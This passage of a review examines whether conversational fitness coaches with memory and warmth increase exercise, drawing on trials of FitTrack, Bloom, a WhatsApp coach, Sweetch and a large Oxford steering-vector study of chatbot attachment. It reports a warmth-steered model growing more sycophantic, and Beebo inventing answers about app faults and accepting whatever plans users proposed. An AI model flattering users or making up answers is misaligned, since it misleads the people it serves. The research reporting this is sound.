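The result most relevant to accountability is that monitoring had a larger effect when people shared the information with others. The effect was 0.19 when they kept it to themselves, 0.47 when they reported it to someone and 0.55 when they monitored their progress in public. The supportive accountability model would predict this pattern. However, the coding scheme defined reporting as telling at least one other person, so the figures don't show whether telling software has the same effect.

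Reporting may not have caused the whole difference. The studies randomised people to monitoring, not to reporting, and programmes that collect reports may differ in other ways, such as offering more advice. Participants may also have tried harder because they wanted to please the researchers. Harkin and colleagues acknowledge that such features may occur together and that they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They recommend experiments that directly compare reported with unreported monitoring.

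The overall effect may also be smaller than 0.40. Adjusting for missing studies with weak results cut it to 0.19, but Harkin and colleagues think this adjustment is too large, because the method can underestimate an effect when studies differ as much as these did. Studies with at least 35 people per group gave an average of 0.33, which seems a reasonable working estimate.

Monitoring can also backfire. In one study that Harkin and colleagues describe, people who monitored their sun exposure with a UV meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one. More often, people avoid looking at their progress when they suspect it is poor. A step counter can do little about this except send a reminder. A coach could ask what went wrong, but people might also avoid the coach if they expect that question.

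### FitTrack and its two Lauras

In late 2002, researchers at MIT ran a trial of a coach that could bring up earlier conversations. Bickmore and Picard's *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* describes the coach, an animated exercise adviser named Laura in a home computer program called FitTrack. Laura spoke in a synthetic voice, and users mostly replied by choosing from a menu. The researchers had scripted 30 daily conversations, but the software could store a user's answers and refer to them. If someone said they liked exercising with a friend, Laura could later ask about opportunities to do so.

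The trial began with 101 people, mostly MIT students, and lasted 30 days, with a follow-up two weeks later. Everyone received a pedometer, charts of their progress and educational pages about walking. The control group used only web forms. A second group also talked with a version of Laura that talked only about exercise. The third group's Laura had the same conversations about exercise but added relational behaviours, including small talk, empathy, humour and livelier body language. She also talked about the time since the last session and when she and the user would next meet.

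| Measure | Web forms only | Exercise-only Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura on day 27 (1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura on day 30 (1 to 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | – | 35% | 69% |
| Steps a day, days 22 to 30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes of activity, days 22 to 30 | 5.32 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| The same measure at the follow-up | 3.08 | 3.88 | 3.67 |

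People with the relational Laura liked her more, felt a stronger bond with her and were more willing to continue than people with the exercise-only Laura. At the last session, twice as many of them chose the menu option that included "I'll miss you" over a plain goodbye. But they did not exercise more, and their average step count was slightly lower. Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. Under a stricter two-tailed test, the difference in bond would have been significant on day 27 but not on day 7.

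FitTrack did not isolate the effect of memory, because the relational version's references to earlier contact came with seven other kinds of behaviour, any of which could have strengthened the bond. The exercise-only Laura also had some memory, since she set daily goals with users and, like the relational version, followed up on them.

It is less clear whether talking to either Laura was better than filling in forms. Bickmore and Picard found no significant differences in activity across the whole sample, but a later paper on the same trial reports that the two Laura groups combined increased their active days significantly more than the control group. The difference was larger among about 45 people who were less active at the start. In the final week, those with either Laura averaged 5.66 days with more than 30 minutes of activity, compared with 3.36 days in the control group. The researchers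 chose this subgroup only after finding that many participants were already active, so the result needs confirmation.

Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, in *Establishing the computer-patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*, report that most interviewees from the same trial who discussed motivation felt responsible to Laura for meeting their goals. One user said that entering the daily numbers "was like a responsibility to someone else". A user of the exercise-only version felt bad about telling Laura that exercise was impossible that day, so her friendly manner was evidently not essential to feeling accountable. Others preferred Laura to a human trainer because they felt less guilty about letting her down.

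For some users, this sense of obligation faded as the conversations became predictable. Laura's scripts contained more than 1,000 dialogue steps, yet most of the users interviewed found her repetitive at some point. One user could almost predict her lines after six or seven days. Another said the repetition removed any sense of obligation: "I didn't feel like I had to impress her in any way". Newer coaches can vary their wording far more, but Bloom's users also complained about repetition, which suggests that more varied wording doesn't fully solve the problem.

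Feeling accountable may also lead people to avoid a coach on bad days. Bickmore and colleagues cite an earlier study of an automated telephone adviser, in which some users chose to call only on days when they had met their goals. If many people behave like this, a coach will have the least contact with users when they most need help, and its memory will overstate how often they meet their goals.

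Activity fell in all three groups after the 30 days. Two weeks later, 63% of the people who completed the study were at or below their starting level. Bickmore and Picard say the drop was sharpest in the relational group, though the groups differed only slightly in active days per week. Three people in the relational group pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running. This could be an early sign of emotional reliance, but people may also object to losing a free program they find useful.

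### Later coaches for older and overweight adults

Bickmore then adapted the approach for older people, many of whom had little experience with computers. In *It's just like you talk to a friend*, Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues recruited 21 adults aged 62 to 84. About half talked with an animated coach on a touch-screen computer at home every day for two months. The coach referred to past conversations and was scripted to shift from talking like a stranger to talking like a friend over a fixed number of sessions. The control group received pedometers and educational pamphlets.

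People with the coach walked significantly more over the two months (p = .004). The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or well-being, but a study of 21 people could have detected only a large effect. The reason people walked more is also unclear, because the coach provided daily conversation and goals as well as a memory of past conversations.

A larger trial in Boston gave older clinic patients a coach on a tablet computer for two months. Northeastern University's *These apps were made for walking* reports that they increased their daily steps while they had the tablets at home. It also reports that people who used a coach at a community centre in California walked eight times as much as a control group, though a ratio that large probably refers to the increase in walking, not the total. Neither trial appears to have varied what the coach remembered.

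Watson, Bickmore and colleagues (2012), in *An Internet-Based Virtual Coach to Promote Physical Activity Adherence in Overweight Adults*, made a more useful comparison of a step counter with and without a coach. They asked all 70 participants to wear a pedometer and look at their step counts on a website. On a home computer, one of the two groups also met with an animated coach that set goals and gave personalised feedback. They concluded that the coach helped people maintain their activity level, though it made no significant difference to the secondary outcomes. Counters alone seem to be poor at helping people maintain activity. But the coach added conversation, goals and feedback together, so its benefit can't be credited to memory.

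The next trial tested Carmen, a virtual adviser that runs on an algorithm by Bickmore's team. Carmen asked users about their progress, and they answered by choosing options on a screen. Researchers randomly assigned ten community centres in California to offer either Carmen or trained human advisers, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. The 245 participants were inactive adults aged 50 or over, nearly all Latino, and could have up to 28 sessions in 12 months. Stanford Medicine's *Both virtual and human coaches help older adults walk more* (2020) notes that participants in both groups wore pedometers and reported their steps to the adviser.

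After a year, people with Carmen had increased their walking by an average of 154 minutes a week, and people with human advisers by 132 minutes, according to Northeastern University's *The new fitness coach might not have a body*. Bickmore was not surprised, and said virtual coaches "don't have bad days". The result seems to conflict with the view of Mohr and colleagues that accountability requires a human. However, the trial had no group without an adviser, so it doesn't show how much of either increase came from reporting to someone. Wearing a pedometer may have caused part of each increase. The trial also didn't compare versions of Carmen with and without a memory.

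### Robots for dieting and cardiac rehabilitation

In *Robots at Home* (2008), Kidd and Breazeal placed a weight-loss robot in people's homes for about six weeks and compared it with a computer and a paper log in a trial with 45 participants. People with the robot recorded their food and exercise for nearly twice as long as the others and felt closer to it. Longer record-keeping is promising, given what Harkin and colleagues found about monitoring, but the study was too short to show whether it led to lasting weight loss. The trial also did not test memory separately.

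*Personalised socially assistive robot for cardiac rehabilitation* (2023), by Irfan and colleagues, describes a study that ran for two and a half years and enrolled 43 heart patients, of whom 26 completed the programme. Some patients had conventional rehabilitation, some exercised with a robot that did not personalise its behaviour, and others had a robot that recognised them, used their names and gave feedback on their progress and attendance. Irfan and colleagues report that the robots supported motivation and adherence, and that personalisation helped keep patients engaged.

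The personalised robot also called patients by name, which they may have liked regardless of what else it remembered. The study had 26 people in three groups, too few to give precise estimates. The robot sometimes failed to recognise patients, which made them think less of it. Fitness apps rarely have this problem because users log in, but a coach that confuses one user's history with another's would probably be worse than one with no memory.

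### Where the 735 extra steps come from

A review by Singh and colleagues estimated that older exercise chatbots increased walking by an average of 735 steps a day (95% confidence interval 441 to 1,029), based on six studies with 1,276 participants. Li and colleagues, who built the WhatsApp coach, mistakenly attribute this figure to 19 trials, which is the number in the whole review, which also covered diet and sleep.

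Some of those six studies had no control group and compared people's steps before and after using a chatbot. In such studies, a change in the weather or the enthusiasm of new volunteers can look like an effect of the software. When Singh and colleagues used only the four randomised trials that measured steps, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.18 standard deviations and was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). If the two figures convert to steps at the same rate, the smaller effect is about 470 steps a day. The randomised evidence was firmer for total physical activity, with an effect of 0.27 across six trials.

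Singh and colleagues also rated the quality of 14 of the 19 trials as weak, and 11 lasted six weeks or less. Eight combined the chatbot with other components such as pedometers, diaries or websites, so part of the benefit may have come from self-monitoring. They found no significant difference in activity between chatbots alone and these combined programmes, or between chatbots that used artificial intelligence and those that did not, but warned that they may have had too few studies to detect such differences.

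The reviews found a larger gain for trackers (1,060 steps) than for chatbots (735), but they covered different people and some of the chatbot programmes included trackers, so we can't conclude that trackers work better. Still, step counters evidently could match the gain from the older chatbots. *Natural Language Processing Chatbot–Based Interventions* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier reviews had not focused on rigorous randomised trials of chatbots that let people write freely. The 735-step gain is therefore a poor guide to what newer coaches can do.

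### Did a stronger bond lead to more exercise?

In FitTrack, the relational behaviours strengthened the bond without increasing exercise, but with about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A much larger trial makes that explanation less convincing. *Using relational agents to increase engagement in computer-based interventions* reports 12-month results for 1,639 Americans whose exercise and sun-protection habits put them at risk. The researchers compared two computer programmes, only one of which had a relational agent, with a control group.

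People with the relational agent used their programme about three times as often as people whose programme had no agent, and found it more helpful. But after a year, 16.6% of them met the exercise criterion, compared with 15.7% of the no-agent group and 13.6% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the two programmes is about five people, which could easily be due to chance.

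People rarely used either programme, though. They averaged 0.142 sessions a week with the agent and 0.048 without it, or roughly seven sessions a year against two or three. Seven conversations may be too few to change how much someone exercises, so a relational coach could still help people who talk to it every week. FitTrack participants talked to Laura almost daily, but only for a month. Neither trial measured the effect of frequent contact over a year.

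On this evidence, a stronger bond with a coach leads people to use it more, or at least to want to, but there is little sign that it leads them to exercise more. More use could still be valuable if it keeps people tracking their activity when they would otherwise have stopped. But use alone is a poor measure of success, because a coach could increase it by being pleasant to talk to without getting anyone to exercise.

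Bickmore and Picard suggested that the bond might not be enough without closer agreement on goals and tasks, the other parts of the working alliance. The relational version of Laura had not improved agreement on either. Both versions followed up on exercise goals, so the kind of memory most likely to improve agreement was largely the same in both groups.

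## Trials of coaches built on language models

A language model can discuss a user's goals in far more detail than FitTrack's scripted coach, Laura, so it might get people to exercise more where Laura's friendliness did not. Two teams have tested such coaches for several weeks on people who wanted to be more active. Jörke and colleagues compared their coach, Bloom, with a version without a language model, and Li and colleagues compared three versions of their WhatsApp coach that differed in empathy. Activity rose in both studies, but neither team found clear evidence that the feature it varied caused the increase.

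### Bloom with and without its language model

The Bloom trial ran in May and June 2025. Jörke and colleagues looked for people who got little or moderate exercise, were at least thinking about getting more, and had worn an Apple Watch regularly for three months. Of 2,397 people who filled in a screening form, 56 enrolled and 54 stayed beyond the first week. Their average age was 43, and they had more education and higher incomes than the general population. The researchers paid them between $126 and $250.

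Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, used the full app with Beebo for four weeks. The other 28 used a version without the language model, similar to a good conventional fitness app. They still made a weekly plan, but chose the activities from a menu. A flower still grew on their lock screen as they completed workouts, and notifications arrived on the same schedule, with wording from templates. They also typed answers to the questions about motives and obstacles that Beebo asked the other group, but the app didn't use them.

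This was a harder test for Beebo than a comparison with a step counter would have been, because both groups made plans, got reminders and wrote about their reasons for exercising, all of which may help. But the second version lacked the chat, tailored plans, written summaries and memory, so any of these could have been the cause if Beebo's users had exercised more.

### Steps and exercise minutes

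Both groups were more active than in the three months before the study. Jörke and colleagues report that participants walked 1,680 more steps a day on average and exercised for 13 more minutes. The share who met the guideline of 150 minutes of activity a week doubled, from 36% to 72%. Only 36 people's watches supplied enough data on exercise minutes, so the number who met the guideline probably rose from 13 to 26.

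The figure of 1,680 steps needs a correction, because it is the gain for people without the language model rather than the average across both groups. The formula for the main analysis subtracts 692 steps for people with Beebo, which leaves a gain of 988. When the team analysed the groups separately, the gains were similar, at 1,648 steps without the language model and 994 with it. An average of the two groups can't be higher than both, as 1,680 is.

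The groups differed less on other measures. The share of people meeting the guideline rose from 31% to 74% among Beebo's users and from 41% to 71% among the rest. Exercise time rose by about 12 minutes a day in each group, and the increases people reported in questionnaires were almost identical. Beebo's users completed 87% of their planned activity, compared with 83% in the other group. None of the differences in the watch data was statistically significant, and the team did not run significance tests on the plans or questionnaires.

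The study had no group without the app, so it is unclear how much of the shared gain came from it. All participants had volunteered, were paid and knew that researchers could see their data. The season may have helped too, since the three months before the study included late winter and early spring. Jörke and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary use.

### The hint of a slower decline

The same analysis contains a more encouraging sign for Beebo. It describes the difference between the groups with a starting gap and a weekly trend. For steps, the estimates give:

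gap in week *w* = −692 + 229 × *w*

If the weeks are numbered 1 to 4, as in the published formula, Beebo's users walked about 460 fewer steps a day than the others in the first week and 230 fewer in the second. The groups were level in the third week, and Beebo's users walked about 220 more steps a day in the fourth. Over the month they averaged about 120 fewer steps a day, a much smaller deficit than 692.

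The trend of 229 steps a week could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −40 to 500 before adjusting for the number of tests, and after the team made that adjustment, the p-values for the trends were all 0.77 or higher. If the trend is real and continued, a coach that looked useless after a month could be well ahead after three. An upward trend is roughly what one would expect if memory mattered, since Beebo had little to remember in the first week and much more in the fourth.

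The trend was in the same direction for steps, distance, energy burned and exercise time, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because one long walk raises all four. The people without Beebo had also made the larger initial jump, so their activity had further to fall. Jörke and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for a longer study, which seems right.

### Beliefs, satisfaction and time in the app

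The groups differed more in how they felt about exercise. On five-point scales, participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with Beebo and 0.8 without it. Satisfaction with activity levels rose by 1.4 and 1.0 points respectively, and satisfaction with physical health by 0.9 and 0.6. Enjoyment of exercise hardly differed between the groups, and confidence in being able to exercise did not change in either. Motivation to adopt a healthier lifestyle rose by 0.4 points without Beebo and stayed flat with it.

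Jörke and colleagues argue that changes in belief come before lasting changes in behaviour, so the benefit may take months to appear. That is plausible, but the team collected dozens of measures, and some would favour Beebo by chance. It is also possible that a kind coach partly makes people content with what they already do, since Beebo's users became more satisfied with their activity without being more active than the others. One user had never thought of digging holes in the garden as exercise and was pleased to learn that it counted. Learning this benefits someone who feels like a failure, but it doesn't increase the amount of exercise they do.

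The surveys also suggest that an attentive first conversation did more to make people feel understood than anything Beebo recalled later. Participants rated whether the app understood their "unique situation and concerns". After the first session, Beebo's users gave an average of 4.38 and the others 3.43. After four weeks, the scores had dropped to 3.88 and 2.71. Most of the final gap therefore existed before Beebo had any earlier conversation to remember.

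People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people without it. On the first day, they averaged about seven minutes, compared with about two minutes for the others. By day 28, they averaged about two and a half minutes, compared with about 12 seconds. The extra time was spread over every screen, not just the chat. As in earlier trials of relational agents, people used the software more but didn't exercise more.

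The group with Beebo used the app for longer but gave it a slightly lower average weekly rating (3.84 against 4.02 out of 5). Their usability scores also fell by 11.6 points out of 100 over the month, compared with 4.7 in the other group. Some users asked Beebo about faults in the app and got invented answers. Many began giving one-word replies as its questions became repetitive. Such short replies are a particular problem for a coach with memory, because it can only remember what users tell it.

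### What users credited with keeping them accountable

In interviews, both groups mostly credited the weekly plan, the notifications and the garden on the lock screen with keeping them accountable. "Making the plan definitely held me accountable", said one participant in the group without a language model. Beebo's users rarely named the chat as the most useful feature, but they valued it for helping them keep to the plan, for example by suggesting a walk round the shops when it rained.

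The language model changed how people described the notifications. Users who received templates called them reminders, while users with the language model often called them messages from Beebo. Jörke and colleagues say these users described Beebo as an accountability partner. One user noticed that Beebo asked how a workout had gone instead of whether it had happened. Another exchanged a few words with it each morning on the way out the door.

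It is unclear from these accounts whether memory contributed. Beebo's plans drew on what people had said about their schedules and injuries, so someone with foot problems could get a plan that allowed for them. Users who praised the plan may therefore have been praising the memory without knowing it. But people whose plans drew on no conversation also felt accountable and walked at least as much, so memory was evidently not necessary for either result.

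Beebo may have been too lenient to provide much accountability. One user complained that it accepted whatever they proposed and that "no trainer worth their fee would do that". Another said it was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan. Others loved the gentle approach, and one was relieved when Beebo advised staying at three days a week instead of adding strength training. Flexibility can help users recover from a missed workout, but it can also make skipping one easier, and an average across 26 people would hide both effects.

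### Empathy in the WhatsApp coach

Li and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a coach works better if it sounds empathetic. They told one version not to express empathy, let a second respond with GPT-4o's usual warmth, and gave a third a method modelled on how health professionals reply to patients. The third version looked for openings for empathy in the user's message, such as self-criticism, and chose a suitable kind of response. Participants switched versions every week, so that over six weeks they would use each one twice.

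Of the 33 people who began, 16 left before they had tried all three versions. The team excluded three more for patchy surveys and one because of a faulty setup. The 13 who remained were aged 19 to 32, and ten were women. Their results favoured different versions on different measures:

| Measure | No empathy | Standard | Clinical empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps a day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
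| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Change in daily steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |

No difference in the table was statistically significant. Li and colleagues emphasise that steps rose most within the weeks of clinical empathy, but individual results varied by 800 steps or more around each average, so a gain of 99 steps means little. They also found that intention to follow advice and confidence in doing so changed more favourably over time with clinical empathy than with no empathy (p = .031 and .047). This evidence is weak because the study tested many outcomes on only 13 people.

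Dropout followed a similar pattern. Of the 18 people who did not finish, nine had last talked to the version without empathy, six to the standard one and three to the one with clinical empathy. If people were equally likely to drop out with each version, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

The versions may also have been too alike. Many participants noticed no change in tone, and some rated the version without empathy as the most empathetic. The researchers also had another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the conversations. Its scores were clearly lower for the version without empathy but did not differ significantly between the other two.

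Reported daily steps rose by about 69 with each day of the study, regardless of version. Li and colleagues suggest that accountability may explain this. One participant felt "pressured to do something" because the coach would ask again, and another found it motivating to sense "someone who's watching you". But the feeling also made a third hesitate to criticise a stress exercise, for fear that the bot would be angry.

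The explanation is reasonable, but the study can't confirm it because every participant had a coach with the same memory and the same schedule of questions. A coach that asked the same questions every 48 hours and remembered nothing might have produced the same rise. Participants also reported their own steps, and those who were doing badly may have been more likely to drop out.

### Automated programmes against human coaches

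In a much larger trial, *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) studied 368 adults who were overweight or obese and had prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes. They referred half to an app called Sweetch, which came with a digital scale, and half to a standard programme in which human coaches led online group sessions, weekly at first and then less often.

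After a year, participants counted as successes if their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, had stayed below 6.5% and they had met one of three targets: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% and exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. According to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, 31.7% succeeded with the app and 31.9% with human coaches. The trial tested for noninferiority, meaning whether the app could be worse than human coaches by more than an agreed margin. The app passed, because the result made it unlikely that its success rate was more than 8.2 percentage points lower.

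Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes this as probably the first phase III trial, the large kind that usually precedes wide use, to show such a result. The trial is good evidence that an app can stand in for a human programme, but poor evidence about coaches that remember conversations, because Sweetch did not hold any. The healthcare review classes Sweetch as "conversational/adaptive AI", but it was only adaptive. It used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts to rewards and penalties, to choose its notifications, based on the user's calendar and a long record of their weight, logged meals, movement and location.

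The trial also compared everyone referred to each programme, whether or not they started. The Brighter Side of News' *A new kind of coach* reports that 93% of the app group began their programme and 64% finished, compared with 83% and about half of the human group. If nobody succeeded without starting, the success rate among starters was about 34% with the app and 38% with human coaches. This doesn't prove that human coaches were better, because the people who started may have differed between the groups. But the app may have matched human coaches overall by being easier to begin, even if it was slightly less effective for those who used it.

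Participants liked human coaching better. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* describes a follow-up in which the human programme scored higher than the app in every area of a 30-item questionnaire. After a year, 46.5% of the app group would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human group would have preferred the app. The researchers thought that live discussion with others had supported people's motivation, and EMJ suggests that more social accountability might narrow the gap. A conversational coach with memory is one way to try this. But the app did just as well as the human programme on the medical targets, so people could like a coach more without becoming healthier.

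*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of the app people found useful. The analysis covered 151 people from the app group, 128 of whom answered a survey at the end. People most valued the features that measured or tracked something. Half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, 47% said so of weight tracking and 45% of activity tracking. Only 29% said the same of the personalised notifications, which used AI to adapt to the user.

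That fits the view that much of the benefit comes from self-monitoring, although people can misjudge what helped them. People who opened the app on more than 175 days also had 2.6 times the odds of success of those who opened it on 49 days or fewer. Lalani and colleagues warn that weight loss may instead have led to the frequent use, since people who are losing weight have a pleasant reason to open the app. More frequent use was not associated with more exercise, but many participants had little room to improve because the median participant already did 250 minutes of activity a week at the start.

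Evidence on chatbots in the same field is much thinner. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* covers 11 studies and counts only the Sweetch trial as randomised. It found only two studies of conversational chatbots, both small and mainly about engagement and whether people thought the software useful. Shenoi (2026) compared a language-model coach with a human in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for change. The software followed the method about as closely as a novice human coach. But the participants were role-playing in practice sessions, so the result concerns conversational skill, not exercise.

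### How many people a test of memory would need

None of these trials varied memory alone, and neither did the trial of Leon, the career coach, whose users had only one conversation.

A proper test would have to be big, because the effect of memory is probably small. In the review by Singh and colleagues, older chatbots increased steps by about 0.28 standard deviations, or 735 steps a day (0.18 in the randomised trials alone), and memory is just one part of a coach. Researchers write the size of an effect in standard deviations as *d*. For two equal groups, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number of people needed is:

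people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For *d* = 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per group, or nearly 800 in all. Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect makes the trial four times as large. The table includes a small correction that statistical software makes. It converts effects into steps at the rate implied by that review, where 0.28 corresponds to 735 steps.

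| True effect (*d*) | Rough equivalent in steps a day | People per group | People in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,100 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 1,300 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 790 | 176 | 352 |
| 0.2 | 525 | 394 | 788 |
| 0.1 | 260 | 1,571 | 3,142 |

Jörke and colleagues calculate that Bloom's trial, with 54 people, could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.78 standard deviations between its groups. If the language model had increased activity by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would have had about an 11% chance of detecting it. Its failure to find an advantage in activity is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The team knew this and chose a small sample so that it could interview everyone at length. The Sweetch trial, with 184 people per group, was big enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations on a measure such as steps, but not one of 0.2.

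Studies in which each person tries every version can be smaller, because people serve as their own comparison. The Stanford team's figures for this design are 15 people for an effect of 0.8 and 90 for one of 0.3, and Li and colleagues had 13. The design also suits tests of empathy better than tests of memory. Researchers can turn off a coach's memory, but users will still remember their earlier conversations, and someone who has grown used to being remembered may react badly when it stops. That reaction would be worth studying, but it wouldn't show how people respond to a coach that has never remembered them.

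Researchers could run a trial with fewer participants if they measured everyone's steps beforehand. If steps before and during the trial had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier figures would roughly halve the required sample, to about 200 per group. Dropout would increase the number of people they need to recruit. At the WhatsApp study's dropout rate, they would have to recruit about 1,000 per group to end up with 394.

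Those numbers are daunting for a university team that interviews every participant, but not for a company with a large user base. WHOOP already lets people turn off its coach's memory. People who do so may value privacy more or dislike the coach, and they may also exercise differently, so comparing them with other users would be misleading. The company would have to assign the setting at random, with users' consent, and keep it in place long enough for the coach to have something worth remembering.

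## Experiments on memory, warmth and attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on memory in a general chatbot, not a fitness coach. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute paid 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations, how hard it tried to befriend the user, and whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics. Memory made little difference to how attached people became. The model's efforts to befriend them and the choice of topic mattered more.

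### Setting a model's warmth

Relationship-seeking, or warmth for short, is behaviour meant to build a personal bond with the user. Such a model jokes, claims to have feelings or life experiences, gradually reveals things about itself and shows it is invested in the user. Developers usually set a model's manner with written instructions, but users can talk the model out of following them. Kirk and colleagues instead used steering, which changes the numbers inside the model while it runs.

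A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a new set of numbers called activations. The team used other models to write about 16,000 training examples, each with a warm reply and a cold one. From these they trained a vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold replies more likely. The dose, written λ, controls the strength:

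steered activations = original activations + λ × vector

Each participant talked to a model with a fixed dose of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. If a user mentioned skipping a run, the model at −1 might list two other times to go, while at +1 it might say that it had been rooting for them and knew the feeling.

In a separate check, 297 people rated conversations at different doses. They rated the model as warmer at higher doses and about equally coherent across doses. Steering also kept the model's warmth stable when simulated users asked it to change its manner halfway through a chat. Its warmth score changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions.

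As the steering dose increased, the model became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but flattery could still explain some of the apparent effect of warmth. Bloom's users made a similar complaint when Beebo accepted whatever plan they proposed.

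### What memory changed

For half the participants, GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation and combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. The summaries covered facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the model had given and anything it had said about itself. From the second day, the software added the summaries to the model's context with an instruction to use them. For the other half, the model had no memory of earlier days.

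Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations. People whose AI had memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, and people whose AI did not gave 33.0. But memory did not make the model significantly more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The researchers report that it improved some signs of a good relationship but mostly had no effect. Memory most clearly affected what people thought the AI was.

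| Rating (0 to 100) | Warm model instead of cold | Personal topics instead of political | Memory instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | no clear effect |
| Helpful | no clear effect | −4.3 | no clear effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

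The shift of 2.98 points towards seeing the AI as a friend has a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 5.50, so the true effect could be tiny. On average, participants still thought of the model as a tool, whether or not it had memory. The 4.53-point effect on consciousness concerns how conscious AI assistants seem in conversation, and most participants still believed that AI is not really conscious.

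A small sample might explain the missing effects in the Bloom trial, but it can't explain them here. A simple comparison with about 1,000 people on each side has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. If memory by itself made people much more attached to a chatbot, this trial should have detected it.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of memory. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. A reply such as "I know how much this matters to you" can sound as if it draws on past conversations, even if it is based only on the user's last message. If a model without memory already seems attentive, adding memory makes less difference.

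That can only be part of the explanation. Real memory raised the ratings by about 50 points, roughly four times as much as warmth did. So most people could tell the difference, but they didn't become much more attached as a result.

The political conversations may have diluted the effect of memory on attachment. Half of the participants discussed government policy, where a chatbot gains little by remembering earlier conversations. The published formulas for the main analysis allow the effect of memory to vary with the model's warmth but not with the topic. If memory increased attachment only in personal conversations, the effect averaged across both topics would be about half of that increase.

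The trial also did not test two of the main effects memory might have in a coach. The model did not agree on an exercise plan with participants and later ask about it, so Kirk and colleagues could not test whether being remembered makes people feel accountable. They also paid participants to return every weekday, and about nine in ten of those who started stayed to the end. Because of these payments, the trial could not show whether a coach's memory keeps people from quitting after a fortnight.

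### Wanting that outlasts liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge, as when someone keeps checking a phone they enjoy less and less. Research on addiction treats this divergence as one route to dependence, so Kirk and colleagues looked for it in the trial.

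The study measured liking by asking participants after every chat to rate how likeable and engaging the model was. It measured wanting by asking them each Friday how far they agreed that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

In the first session, people found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. Sadness at the end of the week was 6 points higher on average with warm models, and it rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, slightly faster with the warm ones. People also felt about 10 points better understood by the warm models, but that feeling faded over the month.

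Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid routine that nearly all of them said they had enjoyed. Pay may explain some of the rise over time, but it can't explain why warm models left people sadder than cold ones, since everyone earned the same rate.

At the end, the researchers announced that they would shut down the servers. Participants could finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among 1,506 people who had only one session with the model, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Warm models did not draw significantly more goodbyes than cold ones on average, partly because the coldest model also drew many. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative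 about it afterwards.

Warm models slightly improved people's mood after each chat, but this effect shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Yet people who had used warm models scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on expecting to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used cold ones.

Personal topics had an even larger effect on that expectation (7.5 points). They also raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warmth. The reliance score combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. A fitness coach is supposed to get people to act on its advice, so a high score wouldn't always be a bad sign. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

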